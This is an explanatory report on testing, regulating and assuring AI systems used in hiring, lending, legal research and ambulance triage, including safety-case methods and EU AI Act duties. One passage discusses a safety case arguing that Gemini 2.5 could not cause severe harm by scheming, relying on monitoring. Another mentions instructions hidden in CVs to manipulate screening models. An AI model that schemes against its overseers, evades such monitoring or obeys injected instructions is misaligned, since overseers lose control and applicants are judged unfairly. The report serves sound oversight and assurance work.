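The researchers' own remedy changes the model's internal calculations. They recorded the numbers the model computed as it processed text about people of different races or genders, and took the difference between the group averages as a "direction" for race or gender. During screening, they moved the model's internal state to the midpoint along that direction so that the difference could no longer affect its decisions. This usually cut the gap to below 1 point and always to below 2.5, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method is promising but requires access to the model's internals, so the retailer with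 an ordinary chatbot subscription can't apply it and would have to rely on the vendor.

### What *Mobley v. Workday* decides about vendors

The most important lawsuit on automated hiring concerns dedicated screening software, not a general chatbot. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that used its software. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

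Workday replied that it only sells software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* on that ground. US discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and Lin reasoned that employers cannot escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the claims of disparate impact, which concern a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. Mobley therefore does not have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate.

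The case has since grown. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged forty and over to join a nationwide age claim, and in July 2025 it included people whom Workday's HiredScore features had screened (Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*). In June 2026 a judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In two filings of 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class actions on race, sex, age and disability (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

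The court has decided that a vendor can be sued as the employer's agent, but nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminate. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the ruling covers what Workday's own AI does but not screening on criteria that an employer chose. On that reasoning, a retailer that writes its own scoring instructions for a chatbot would probably bear much of the responsibility, though the court has not considered such a case.

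Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It adds that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence about the software, because people generally join such a lawsuit after being rejected. Workday also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it. The court had refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which belongs to the employers. Without ages, nobody can calculate the selection rates that an age claim normally relies on, which is a serious problem for the applicants. An employer that wants to know whether its tool is fair has to collect applicants' ages from the start.

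### How often do legal tools get the law wrong?

A legal research tool normally searches a database of real judgments and has a language model write an answer from what it finds (retrieval-augmented generation). This should prevent invented cases, but the model can still misdescribe a real one. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading commercial tools and found that 17% to 33% of answers were false or misleading, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Their article appeared in 2025, and vendors have had access to far better models since, so the figures are now more useful as a warning about the method than as an estimate of current products' error rates.

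Newer scores measure something slightly different from older ones, so a law firm can't convert one into the other. Fable 5.1 fell short on about four out of five assignments in a legal benchmark that grades complete documents. A missing point in such a document is often less serious than a false statement of law.

General-purpose models have also invented legal decisions that lawyers then cited in court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies, they used ChatGPT to produce those too, and in June 2023 the judge fined them $5,000. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that a database of similar cases built by the researcher Damien Charlotin had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026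 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

Some of the fall may be due to delays in adding cases. The figures imply about 1,400 cases up to the end of March, but the 17 May version of Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* held only 1,455. Charlotin therefore probably added many of the spring cases weeks or months after the decisions, and the autumn figures may rise in the same way. The count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. It mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses invented material that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026)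 reached 100 UK cases in October, but it also counts suspected cases, so the two totals are not comparable.

Better models could also make mistakes that are harder to catch. Anyone who looks up an invented case will find nothing, but that check won't expose a false account of a real case. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had revised the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place.

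### Which checks can a general claim not replace?

A vendor's statement that its model passed a bias test can help the retailer choose between chatbots, but the retailer still has to test its own setup. It could take the CVs from a past vacancy and run them with the instructions, job advertisement and company description it intends to use. It should first run the unchanged CVs several times, because a chatbot may rank them differently each time. It could then change the name on one CV at a time and see whether that person enters or leaves the top twenty.

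Changing the names on CVs is only a first test. Keita and colleagues cite a review of field experiments in which human employers discriminated against disabled and older candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities, but most audits of language models focus on race and gender. Age is harder to test because an older applicant's CV normally contains more experience, so the two versions can't be identical in every other respect. The retailer could change graduation and employment dates while keeping the number of years in relevant jobs the same.

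The retailer also has to find out whether the chatbot picks good candidates. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares language models with a specialised hiring model on accuracy and bias, and concludes that a well-designed model can do well on both. For a single employer, a reasonable minimum is to have recruiters read a random sample of the rejected CVs without seeing the scores. Once the system is in use, the retailer needs selection rates by group, combined across enough vacancies to be reliable. It should repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model or anyone edits the instructions, so its contract must require the vendor to announce such changes.

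A lender needs to run the same paired tests, varying neighbourhoods as well as names, and should compare the reasons for refusal with the applicant's file. In a law firm, someone has to open every case the tool cites and read the passage the argument relies on. Checking only that the case exists would have missed the errors that remained in the corrected Delaware brief.

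## How can anyone show that a system is safe enough for one use?

Suppose the ambulance service runs its triage system in shadow mode for a few months, and the system never gives an emergency too low a priority. That result would be weak evidence of safety if there had been ten emergencies, and much stronger evidence if there had been 30,000. The service can use simple arithmetic to work out how strong the evidence is, and the number of emergencies limits what testing alone can establish. To show more than that, the service needs an argument that also draws on the system's design and the checks around it.

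### What does a test without failures prove?

Take a system that fails on a fraction p of cases, and assume that each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails once in 100 cases would get through a 100-case test 37% of the time, so a clean result does not rule out such a failure rate. To rule it out with 95% confidence, the tester needs so many cases that a system this bad would pass only 5% of the time:

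(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models turned written descriptions into formal engineering models. After automatic checks and corrections, all 604 outputs met the required format. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or one in 200.

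Any failure during the test raises the number of trials needed for 95% confidence:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The tester has to decide how many failures to allow before starting. If a tester plans 30,000 trials, sees one failure and carries on to 47,000, a system that fails on average once in 10,000 cases gets two chances to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.7%. A good system can also fail the test. One that fails on average once in 100,000 cases, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore calculates the number of test cases from both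 the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one.

For the ambulance service, the trials that matter most are emergencies. If the service takes 100,000 calls a year and 2% are emergencies, it handles 2,000 emergencies a year. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 emergencies, or 1.5 million calls, which the service would receive in 15 years. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 emergencies, or 150,000 calls, which it would receive in 18 months. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one missed emergency every five years, and 1 in 1,000 would mean two every year.

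### Enriched test sets

The usual shortcut is an enriched test set, which contains a much higher share of emergencies than ordinary traffic. The service could mix recordings of 3,000 past emergencies from several regions with 3,000 other calls, and so test on 6,000 calls instead of 150,000. The overall error rate on such a set doesn't estimate the error rate in real use until the tester weights each class of cases by how often it occurs there. If the system gets 1% of emergencies and 5% of other calls wrong, its raw error rate on this set is 3%. In real traffic, where 2% of calls are emergencies, its error rate would be 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 5%, or 4.9%.

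Weighting can't correct for differences between the emergencies in the set and real ones. Recordings of known emergencies leave out those that nobody recognised, which are probably the hardest. Invented cases are often too tidy, and an actor who knows the diagnosis may mention the important symptom sooner than a frightened caller would. If nurses take part in the test, they will also notice that every second call is an emergency and become more alert. An enriched set is a good way to find out which emergencies the system misses, but the service still needs to test on ordinary calls to learn how nurses behave when most alarms are false.

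### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear plants long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

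Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because common faults tend to appear first and the rarer ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers removed the first few bugs. They extrapolated from that trend and estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

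In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who knows only that a system has run for a time T without failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is T / (T + t). After six faultless months, the triage system would have an even chance of another six and a 20% chance of another two years. The observer can justify more confidence only with other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design or the record of similar products. Even a good record adds limited confidence, since the same kind of reasoning gives a vendor whose last eight products all met their safety targets a 90% chance of meeting the target with the ninth.

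A backup helps less when it tends to miss the same cases as the system it checks. If a model and a nurse each miss one emergency in 100, they would both miss only one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but could both miss as many as one in 100 if they find the same calls difficult. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. An unusual heart attack may be hard for both nurses and models to recognize. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) concludes that when nobody can say how far the components' errors overlap, a backup should be counted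 as improving safety only as much as tests of the whole arrangement can show.

A triage line does not need to be as reliable as a flight computer, but it reaches the limits of testing much sooner. A flight computer processes ten or more inputs a second, whereas testing a triage line requires someone to find out what was actually wrong with each caller.

### Why language models strain the assumptions

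The 3/n rule assumes that test cases are independent and resemble real ones, and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions are harder to satisfy with language models.

Littlewood and Strigini warned that a reliability figure applies only to the environment in which testers measured it, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. Likewise, a figure measured on triage calls from one region or season applies only to that region or season. Even realistic tests can miss rare faults, because users send far more queries than testers do. A fault that affects one query in 50,000 would probably not appear in 3,000 test cases, but it would occur about 20 times in a million queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses this by giving each query a continuous risk score and extrapolating how the risk grows with the number of queries. That could give the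 service an early warning, but the forecast still depends on the test queries being like the real ones.

Errors also cluster on certain inputs. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested models on 200 radiology questions and found that the clinically serious errors came from a small subset of the questions. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), models answered questions built from templates in which names, places and numbers varied. The failures were spread evenly across the names and places but were concentrated on a few numbers.

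Clustering matters because variations of a test case are so easy to produce. If the ambulance service writes 2,000 patient stories and changes the name, age and wording of each to make 15 versions, it has 30,000 transcripts. But if all versions of a story tend to succeed or fail together, the test contains only about 2,000 independent trials. Finding no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 670, whereas 30,000 independent trials would rule out rates above 1 in 10,000.

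Repeating the same prompt also leaves other prompts untested, but it shows how much a model's answers vary. A language model can give different answers to identical input, so a call that gets the right priority today may get the wrong one tomorrow. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports 9,000 outputs per model from only 90 prompts. Its results also depended on the definition of failure. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in about 6% of its outputs, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in about 14%. A triage service has to decide before testing whether an unintelligible answer, which a nurse would notice at once, counts the same as a plausible wrong one.

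Updates can invalidate all the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only another long run without failures would rule this out. If a vendor replaced its model every six months, the service could never finish an 18-month test on one version. Rerunning recorded calls on each new version would catch many regressions, but not new kinds of fault that the recordings do not contain. The contract should therefore let the service stay on a tested version until it has finished testing the next.

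### Safe compared with what?

The number of trials needed depends on the target, and the targets so far have been arbitrary. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists three sources for a target: the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the views of experts and users who know the setting.

Nurses miss emergencies too, so a triage service that insisted on a perfect system would reject systems that make fewer errors than its nurses do. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly that human surgery fails often enough for a moderately dependable surgical robot to reduce the risk. There are still reasons to ask more of software than of the people it replaces. A fault in the software affects every similar call until somebody notices, whereas a nurse's bad habit affects only that nurse's calls.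 Current practice may also be poor because the service is short of staff, in which case matching it would be a low standard.

Many specifications mix fixed and comparative targets. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite system for detecting wildfires that must identify at least 95% of the active fires its instrument captures and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. In another of the paper's examples, a comparison with clinicians exposed a hazard. A model for treating sepsis recommended sudden changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made such changes in 3% of the same cases. After the researchers trained the model with a penalty for sudden changes, its figure fell to 8%. A large departure from normal practice needs an explanation before anyone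 uses the model to treat patients, although the clinicians were not necessarily right every time.

Researchers can run a non-inferiority trial to show that a new system is not much worse than current practice. They first choose a margin, the largest loss of performance they would accept. They then randomly assign calls to the new system or to current practice, count the emergencies each one misses, and calculate an upper confidence limit for how many more emergencies the new system misses. The new system passes only if that limit is below the margin.

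Suppose nurses miss 5% of emergencies and the service accepts a margin of two percentage points. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing a system that is exactly as good as the nurses, the trial needs about 1,500 emergencies in each group by the standard formula, or 150,000 calls in all. If the nurses miss 75 and the system misses 78, the difference is 0.2 points and the upper limit is about 1.5, so the system passes. If the system misses 90, the difference is one point and the upper limit is about 2.4, so it fails, even though the difference could easily be due to chance. A vendor that reports "no significant difference" from human staff has therefore not shown that its system is as good as they are, and smaller trials are more likely to produce that result.

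Choosing the margin means deciding how much harm to accept. With 2,000 emergencies a year, a two-point margin allows up to 40 more to be missed. A one-point margin would require four times as many calls in the trial, or about six years of the service's traffic. If each new version is allowed to be two points worse than the last, three updates could raise the miss rate from 5% to 11%, so the service should compare every version with the original nurses. Careless trials also favour a poor system. For example, if nurses quietly correct the system's priorities during the trial, the two groups will look alike.

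### A safety case for one narrow use

A safety case uses these kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to Habli and colleagues, the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and other industries followed after their own disasters. Regulators set the goals, and the operator has to explain how its system meets them.

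Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, divide the safety case for an AI system into linked arguments. The ethical argument covers who benefits and who bears the risk. The system argument covers the software, the people who use it and the place where they work. Arguments about each model sit under the system argument and depend on whether the model serves one purpose or is general-purpose. The York group's earlier AMLAS method takes a machine-learning component through six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The group designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn one task from labelled examples. An ambulance service that buys a language model can follow the scoping, requirements, verification and deployment stages, but the vendor controls the original data and training.

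The first step is to narrow the use. The service can't collect enough evidence to show that a model is safe enough to set every priority by itself. It has a better chance if a nurse still takes the call and enters a priority, and the software then reads the nurse's notes. The software may suggest raising the priority to an emergency, but never lowering it, and the nurse makes the final decision. The service uses the software only for adults who can manage without an interpreter, and records the exact model, instructions and software version. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a system is safe from the claim that it is safe under certain constraints, and the service should make only the second claim.

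The next step is the hazard analysis. Under AMLAS, the analysts start with the harm to people, work out how the model could contribute to it, and turn each contribution into a measurable requirement. Because the software can't lower a priority, a missed alert on its own leaves the caller no worse off than today. The remaining hazards come mostly from how nurses respond and from ambulances sent unnecessarily.

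Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, shows how to turn such a list into claims, using a pump that delivers insulin. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Hawkins then defines the pump, "routine use" and "adequately safe", and makes one claim for each hazard: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. For the ambulance service, the top claim could be that nurses with the alerts miss fewer emergencies than nurses without them, and that the extra ambulances do not delay help for others beyond an agreed limit. The claims below it might look like this:

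| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses question callers less carefully because they expect the software to catch mistakes | Nurses' first priorities remain as accurate as before | Trial of nurses with and without alerts | The nurse enters a priority before the software runs |
| False alerts send ambulances to people who do not need them | Unnecessary dispatches rise by no more than an agreed number | Dispatch and hospital records from the trial | The nurse can reject an alert |
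| Nurses start to ignore alerts because most are false | Nurses act on an agreed share of correct alerts | Trial records and interviews | The service limits the number of alerts per shift |
| The software slows down or stops | No call waits for the software | Tests in which staff switch it off during calls | The existing procedure continues without it |

The wildfire system's rule on false alarms would not work here. Because this software can raise priorities but not lower them, it can only add unnecessary dispatches, and the service has to decide how many it would accept for each emergency caught. That is a judgement about patients and resources, and the case should name the person who made it.

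The main evidence would be a trial with about 1,500 emergencies in each group. If nurses without alerts miss 75 emergencies and nurses with alerts miss 45, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The service should assign each nurse, rather than each call, to a group, because a nurse who gets alerts on some calls may become less careful on all of them. Calls handled by the same nurse are not fully independent, so the trial would have to be somewhat larger than a formula that assumes independent calls would suggest.

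The argument then has to include the reasons this evidence supports the claim. The trial used the same software version, the same kinds of callers, and nurses with ordinary training, and the researchers traced what happened to patients the nurses had ranked low. Hawkins recommends keeping such reasons for confidence separate from the main argument about hazards. Otherwise, pages about staff qualifications and document control can make it hard to tell whether patients will be safe.

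The residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards. If the trial result holds in ordinary use, nurses would miss about 60 of 2,000 emergencies a year instead of 100. The software would also raise false alerts on 1% of the 98,000 other calls, or 980 a year, which is about 25 for every emergency it caught that nurses would otherwise have missed. Nurses might tolerate nearly three false alerts a day across the whole service, but the trial would have to show that they do. Callers who need an interpreter would get none of the benefit and might wait longer for an ambulance. Habli and colleagues argue that nobody should bear a risk without sharing in the benefit. By that standard, the service would have to change the arrangement or set a date for extending the software to those callers.

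Finally, the case should include the conditions under which the service will switch the software off. Some are simple, such as a change to a model that the service has not tested, or a fault that delays calls. A limit on missed emergencies is harder to set. At 60 a year, the service would expect an average of five a month, but chance alone would produce nine or more in about one month in 15. If the service withdrew the software after one such month, it would have a better than even chance of stopping a good system within a year. The service could instead review every missed emergency and withdraw the software if the total over six months passed a limit set in advance.

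### Can a customer reuse the developer's safety case?

Much of this work would be easier if the model's developer supplied part of the argument. Several leading developers now refer to safety cases in their risk frameworks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the use of such cases as limited and their suitability for general-purpose AI as contested.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals of its own. The researchers imagined a company that makes robots for shared workspaces and wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its software.

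The imaginary company could not rely on that case. Google DeepMind had made the claim only for use inside Google, where it could assume that its own staff and monitoring would catch problems. Customers do not receive that staff or monitoring with the model. Barrett and colleagues defined "severe harm" as harm above $1 billion, whereas the robot company wanted to keep losses below $10 million and the risk of injury very low. Some objections to the argument also remained unresolved after review. The team narrowed the use to product development and added its own controls. It also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in controls and evidence.

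The exercise shows what customers should look for in developers' evidence, but it involved a fictional company and one published case, so it doesn't show that such evidence is useless to them. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply safety cases for their models as components, as makers of car and railway parts do. Such a case would state the conditions under which its claims hold, describe how the model fails, and apply to one identified version. The ambulance service could then skip some tests of the model and concentrate on its nurses and callers. Barrett and colleagues know of no developer that supplies such a case today.

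A safety case can easily include a number that has no support. The top claim in the team's own draft included a target of 1 in 10,000, and they listed as an open objection that nobody had explained where the figure came from.

### Do safety cases work?

Nobody has strong evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this and say that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible. Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a "bold statement" and thought it explained much of the attention the paper received. The comparison can't settle the matter, because offshore drilling is dangerous work and British regulators required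 safety cases there only after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. A fair test would compare similar sites with and without safety cases.

Both sides cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. In the official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" because it was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the review to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. Together, the findings suggest that a bad safety case is worse than none because it persuades people that somebody has dealt with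 the danger.

Confirmation bias is the more serious objection, because it can affect even people who are doing their best. An author trying to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case without this bias. Supporters of safety cases largely accept this objection. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, for example, reject the complaint that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they regard confirmation bias as a credible risk.

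Hawkins's answer is to build disagreement into the process. After each step of the argument, the people writing the safety case look for reasons why the claim might be false, or why the evidence might not support it even if it is true. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and its writers revisit it whenever the system or its use changes. The method is sensible, but Hawkins demonstrates it on an example and does not test whether it makes the writers less biased. As two cheap additional protections, the ambulance service could set its margins and withdrawal limits before it sees any results, and pay someone with no stake in the project to write the strongest case against the launch.

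Language models have made the paperwork problem worse, because they can write a convincing safety case that nobody involved understands. Barrett and colleagues suggest questioning the person who signs it. That person would have to explain the argument, predict how the system would behave in new circumstances, and say what they do not understand and whether it matters. For example, the medical director of the ambulance service might have to predict the effect on missed emergencies if the software failed unnoticed for a night. Barrett and colleagues have designed such questions but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

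## What must a provider do before a high-risk system enters the EU market?

Before a provider first sells a high-risk system in the EU, the law requires it to produce much of the evidence that an ambulance service might gather voluntarily, in a safety case, to find out whether its triage software is safe. This is hardest for products like the recruitment firm's ranking tool, which depends on a language model that another company trained, hosts and can change. The Act holds the firm responsible for the whole system, including the model it cannot inspect.

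### Risk management and data

Under Article 9, the provider must manage risks for as long as the system is on the market. It must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. Where it can, it must remove a risk through the system's design before relying on safeguards, warnings or training. Before selling the system, it must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, and it must judge any remaining risk acceptable.

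One obvious risk is that the ranking tool places applicants from some groups below equally good applicants from others. Karvonen and Marks found that details such as a description of the employer's culture can widen such gaps, so the firm could remove part of the risk by keeping that text out of the prompt. The firm knows much less about the model's other weaknesses and has to look for them by testing from the outside.

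The Act sets no level of acceptable risk. According to *AI Risk Management*, a page by the German standards institute DIN, the draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels. One vendor could accept a tool that selects women at 80% of the rate for men while another insisted on 95%, and both could follow the standard. The standard covers hiring software, lifts and exam marking, so it could hardly set one number for all of them. A customer who is told that a tool complies should therefore ask which thresholds it passed.

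Article 10 requires the data for training, validating and testing a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. A company that trains a small model on its own past hiring decisions can check this, but the recruitment firm can't examine the text used to train a commercial language model. Even the model's developer would struggle to show that the text represents applicants for warehouse jobs in Portugal.

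The firm may have to apply the rules only to its test data, because that is all they cover when the development of a system does not use "techniques involving the training of AI models". A firm that only writes prompts could argue that it trained nothing, but an authority could reply that the system still contains a trained model. The 2026 amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept this wording and did not settle the question.

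The authority's reading would prevent almost anyone from lawfully building a hiring tool on a commercial language model. Legislators probably did not intend that, because they also require providers to document how they used other companies' pre-trained systems. But under the firm's reading, nobody has to check whether the model's training data suit hiring. The Commission is due to publish guidelines on these requirements, which could settle the question. Until then, the firm should concentrate on its test data, which it controls and has to get right under either reading. If it fine-tunes the model on CVs, the full rules apply to those CVs.

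To test for bias, the firm may need to know applicants' ethnicity or disabilities, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The amendment allows providers, and now also deployers such as the retailer, to use such data to detect and correct bias when synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data, which is awkward for anyone using a hosted model. The firm would have to send the model only the CVs, keep the ethnicity and disability data on its own computers, and match them to the scores afterwards. Even then, a CV may itself reveal a disability. Age and sex are not classed as especially sensitive, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

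### Documentation, logs and instructions

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before selling the system. The documentation must describe the system's design, data, tests and risk management in enough detail for an authority to judge whether the system complies. The provider can document its own instructions, filters and ranking code, but it depends on the developer's disclosures to document the model. The amendment makes this somewhat easier by letting smaller companies use a simplified form and letting authorities fine a supplier that breaches its duty under Article 25 to help the provider.

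Developers that have clearly ruled out high-risk uses are exempt from part of that duty, but CERRE notes that the separate duty on component suppliers has no such exception. It is therefore unclear whether a developer that has forbidden the use of its system for hiring must still help a firm that builds the system into a hiring tool.

Under Article 12, a system must automatically record events that help people trace risks and notice substantial modifications. For each application, the ranking tool should record the CV, the full instructions, the model version and the result. Recording the model version can be difficult with a hosted service, because the developer's safety filter may pass a request to an older model. The recruitment firm has to log which model scored the applicant, but it can do so only if the developer's service reports it.

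Article 13 requires instructions that allow the deployer to understand the system's output and use it properly. They cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, the circumstances that increase risk and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. For accuracy, the firm could usefully report that, across 50 past vacancies, the tool's top twenty included 83% of the applicants whom two recruiters independently wanted to interview. The firm has to measure that figure itself because the model's developer has never seen the product, and a benchmark score from the model's system card does not meet the requirement.

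### Accuracy, security and the quality management system

The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) and make it appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout its life (Article 15). A firm that controls its own software can maintain that performance by not changing the software. The recruitment firm relies on a developer's model, so it has to ask the developer to keep a fixed version available and to say for how long.

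Article 15 also covers attacks that exploit the model, such as instructions hidden in a CV. Under the amendment, a system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. It still has to meet the requirements on accuracy and robustness.

Article 17 requires the provider to have a written quality management system that covers testing, data, risk management, incident reports, record-keeping and the handling of changes. The system must also include measures to secure supplies, which for this firm means a plan for when the developer retires the model. The simplest plan is to keep a second model tested and ready. The amendment allows small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies to simplify parts of the quality management system, which previously only the very smallest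 companies could do.

### Who carries out the conformity assessment?

Once this work is complete, somebody has to check it against the Act. Article 43 determines who.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses outside biometrics, such as hiring, credit and exam marking | The provider, under Annex VI |
| Biometrics covered by Annex III, if the provider follows harmonised standards for all the technical requirements | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
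| The same biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider follows only part of them | A notified body, under Annex VII |
| The same biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities, if the assessment needs an outside body | The market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| Products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added |

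Under Annex VI, the provider checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the AI system as the documentation describes. The provider does not have to show the documentation to anyone outside the company before selling the system.

Under Annex VII, the notified body reviews the quality management system and the documentation. It can examine the data sets, ask for more tests or run its own, and, as a last resort, request access to the trained model. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. A company that builds a face-matching product on another developer's model may be unable to provide this access or retrain the model without the developer's help.

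The triage line's route depends on whether its software counts as a medical device. If it does, the amendment confirms that the provider follows the medical device procedure, even though Annex III also lists emergency triage. If it does not, the provider carries out the assessment alone.

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. If the system is for a listed use, the provider also registers it in an EU database. Systems for critical infrastructure go in national registers instead, and entries for law enforcement and migration are not public. The CE marking on the ranking tool means only that the recruitment firm declares compliance. If a notified body had taken part in the assessment, its identification number would follow the marking, so the retailer can check whether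 one was involved.

### When does an update need a new assessment?

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. The modified product counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. CERRE points out that general EU product guidance does not require repeating tests of aspects the change did not affect. The firm could therefore reuse its earlier checks of the login screen after replacing the language model, but it would have to repeat nearly every test of the ranking.

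CERRE's main example is also a retailer. It buys a tool that the vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, feeding it performance reviews and attendance records and adding an analysis of video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if nobody planned for the change. It also gives four harder cases but doesn't resolve them. The right-hand column contains a suggested answer to each.

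| Change | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, including senior jobs | New assessment, because nobody tested the tool on those applicants |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications | No new assessment if the vendor planned it and the results stay within set limits |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and the cut-off in the vendor's settings | No new assessment if the vendor tested the range of settings it offers |
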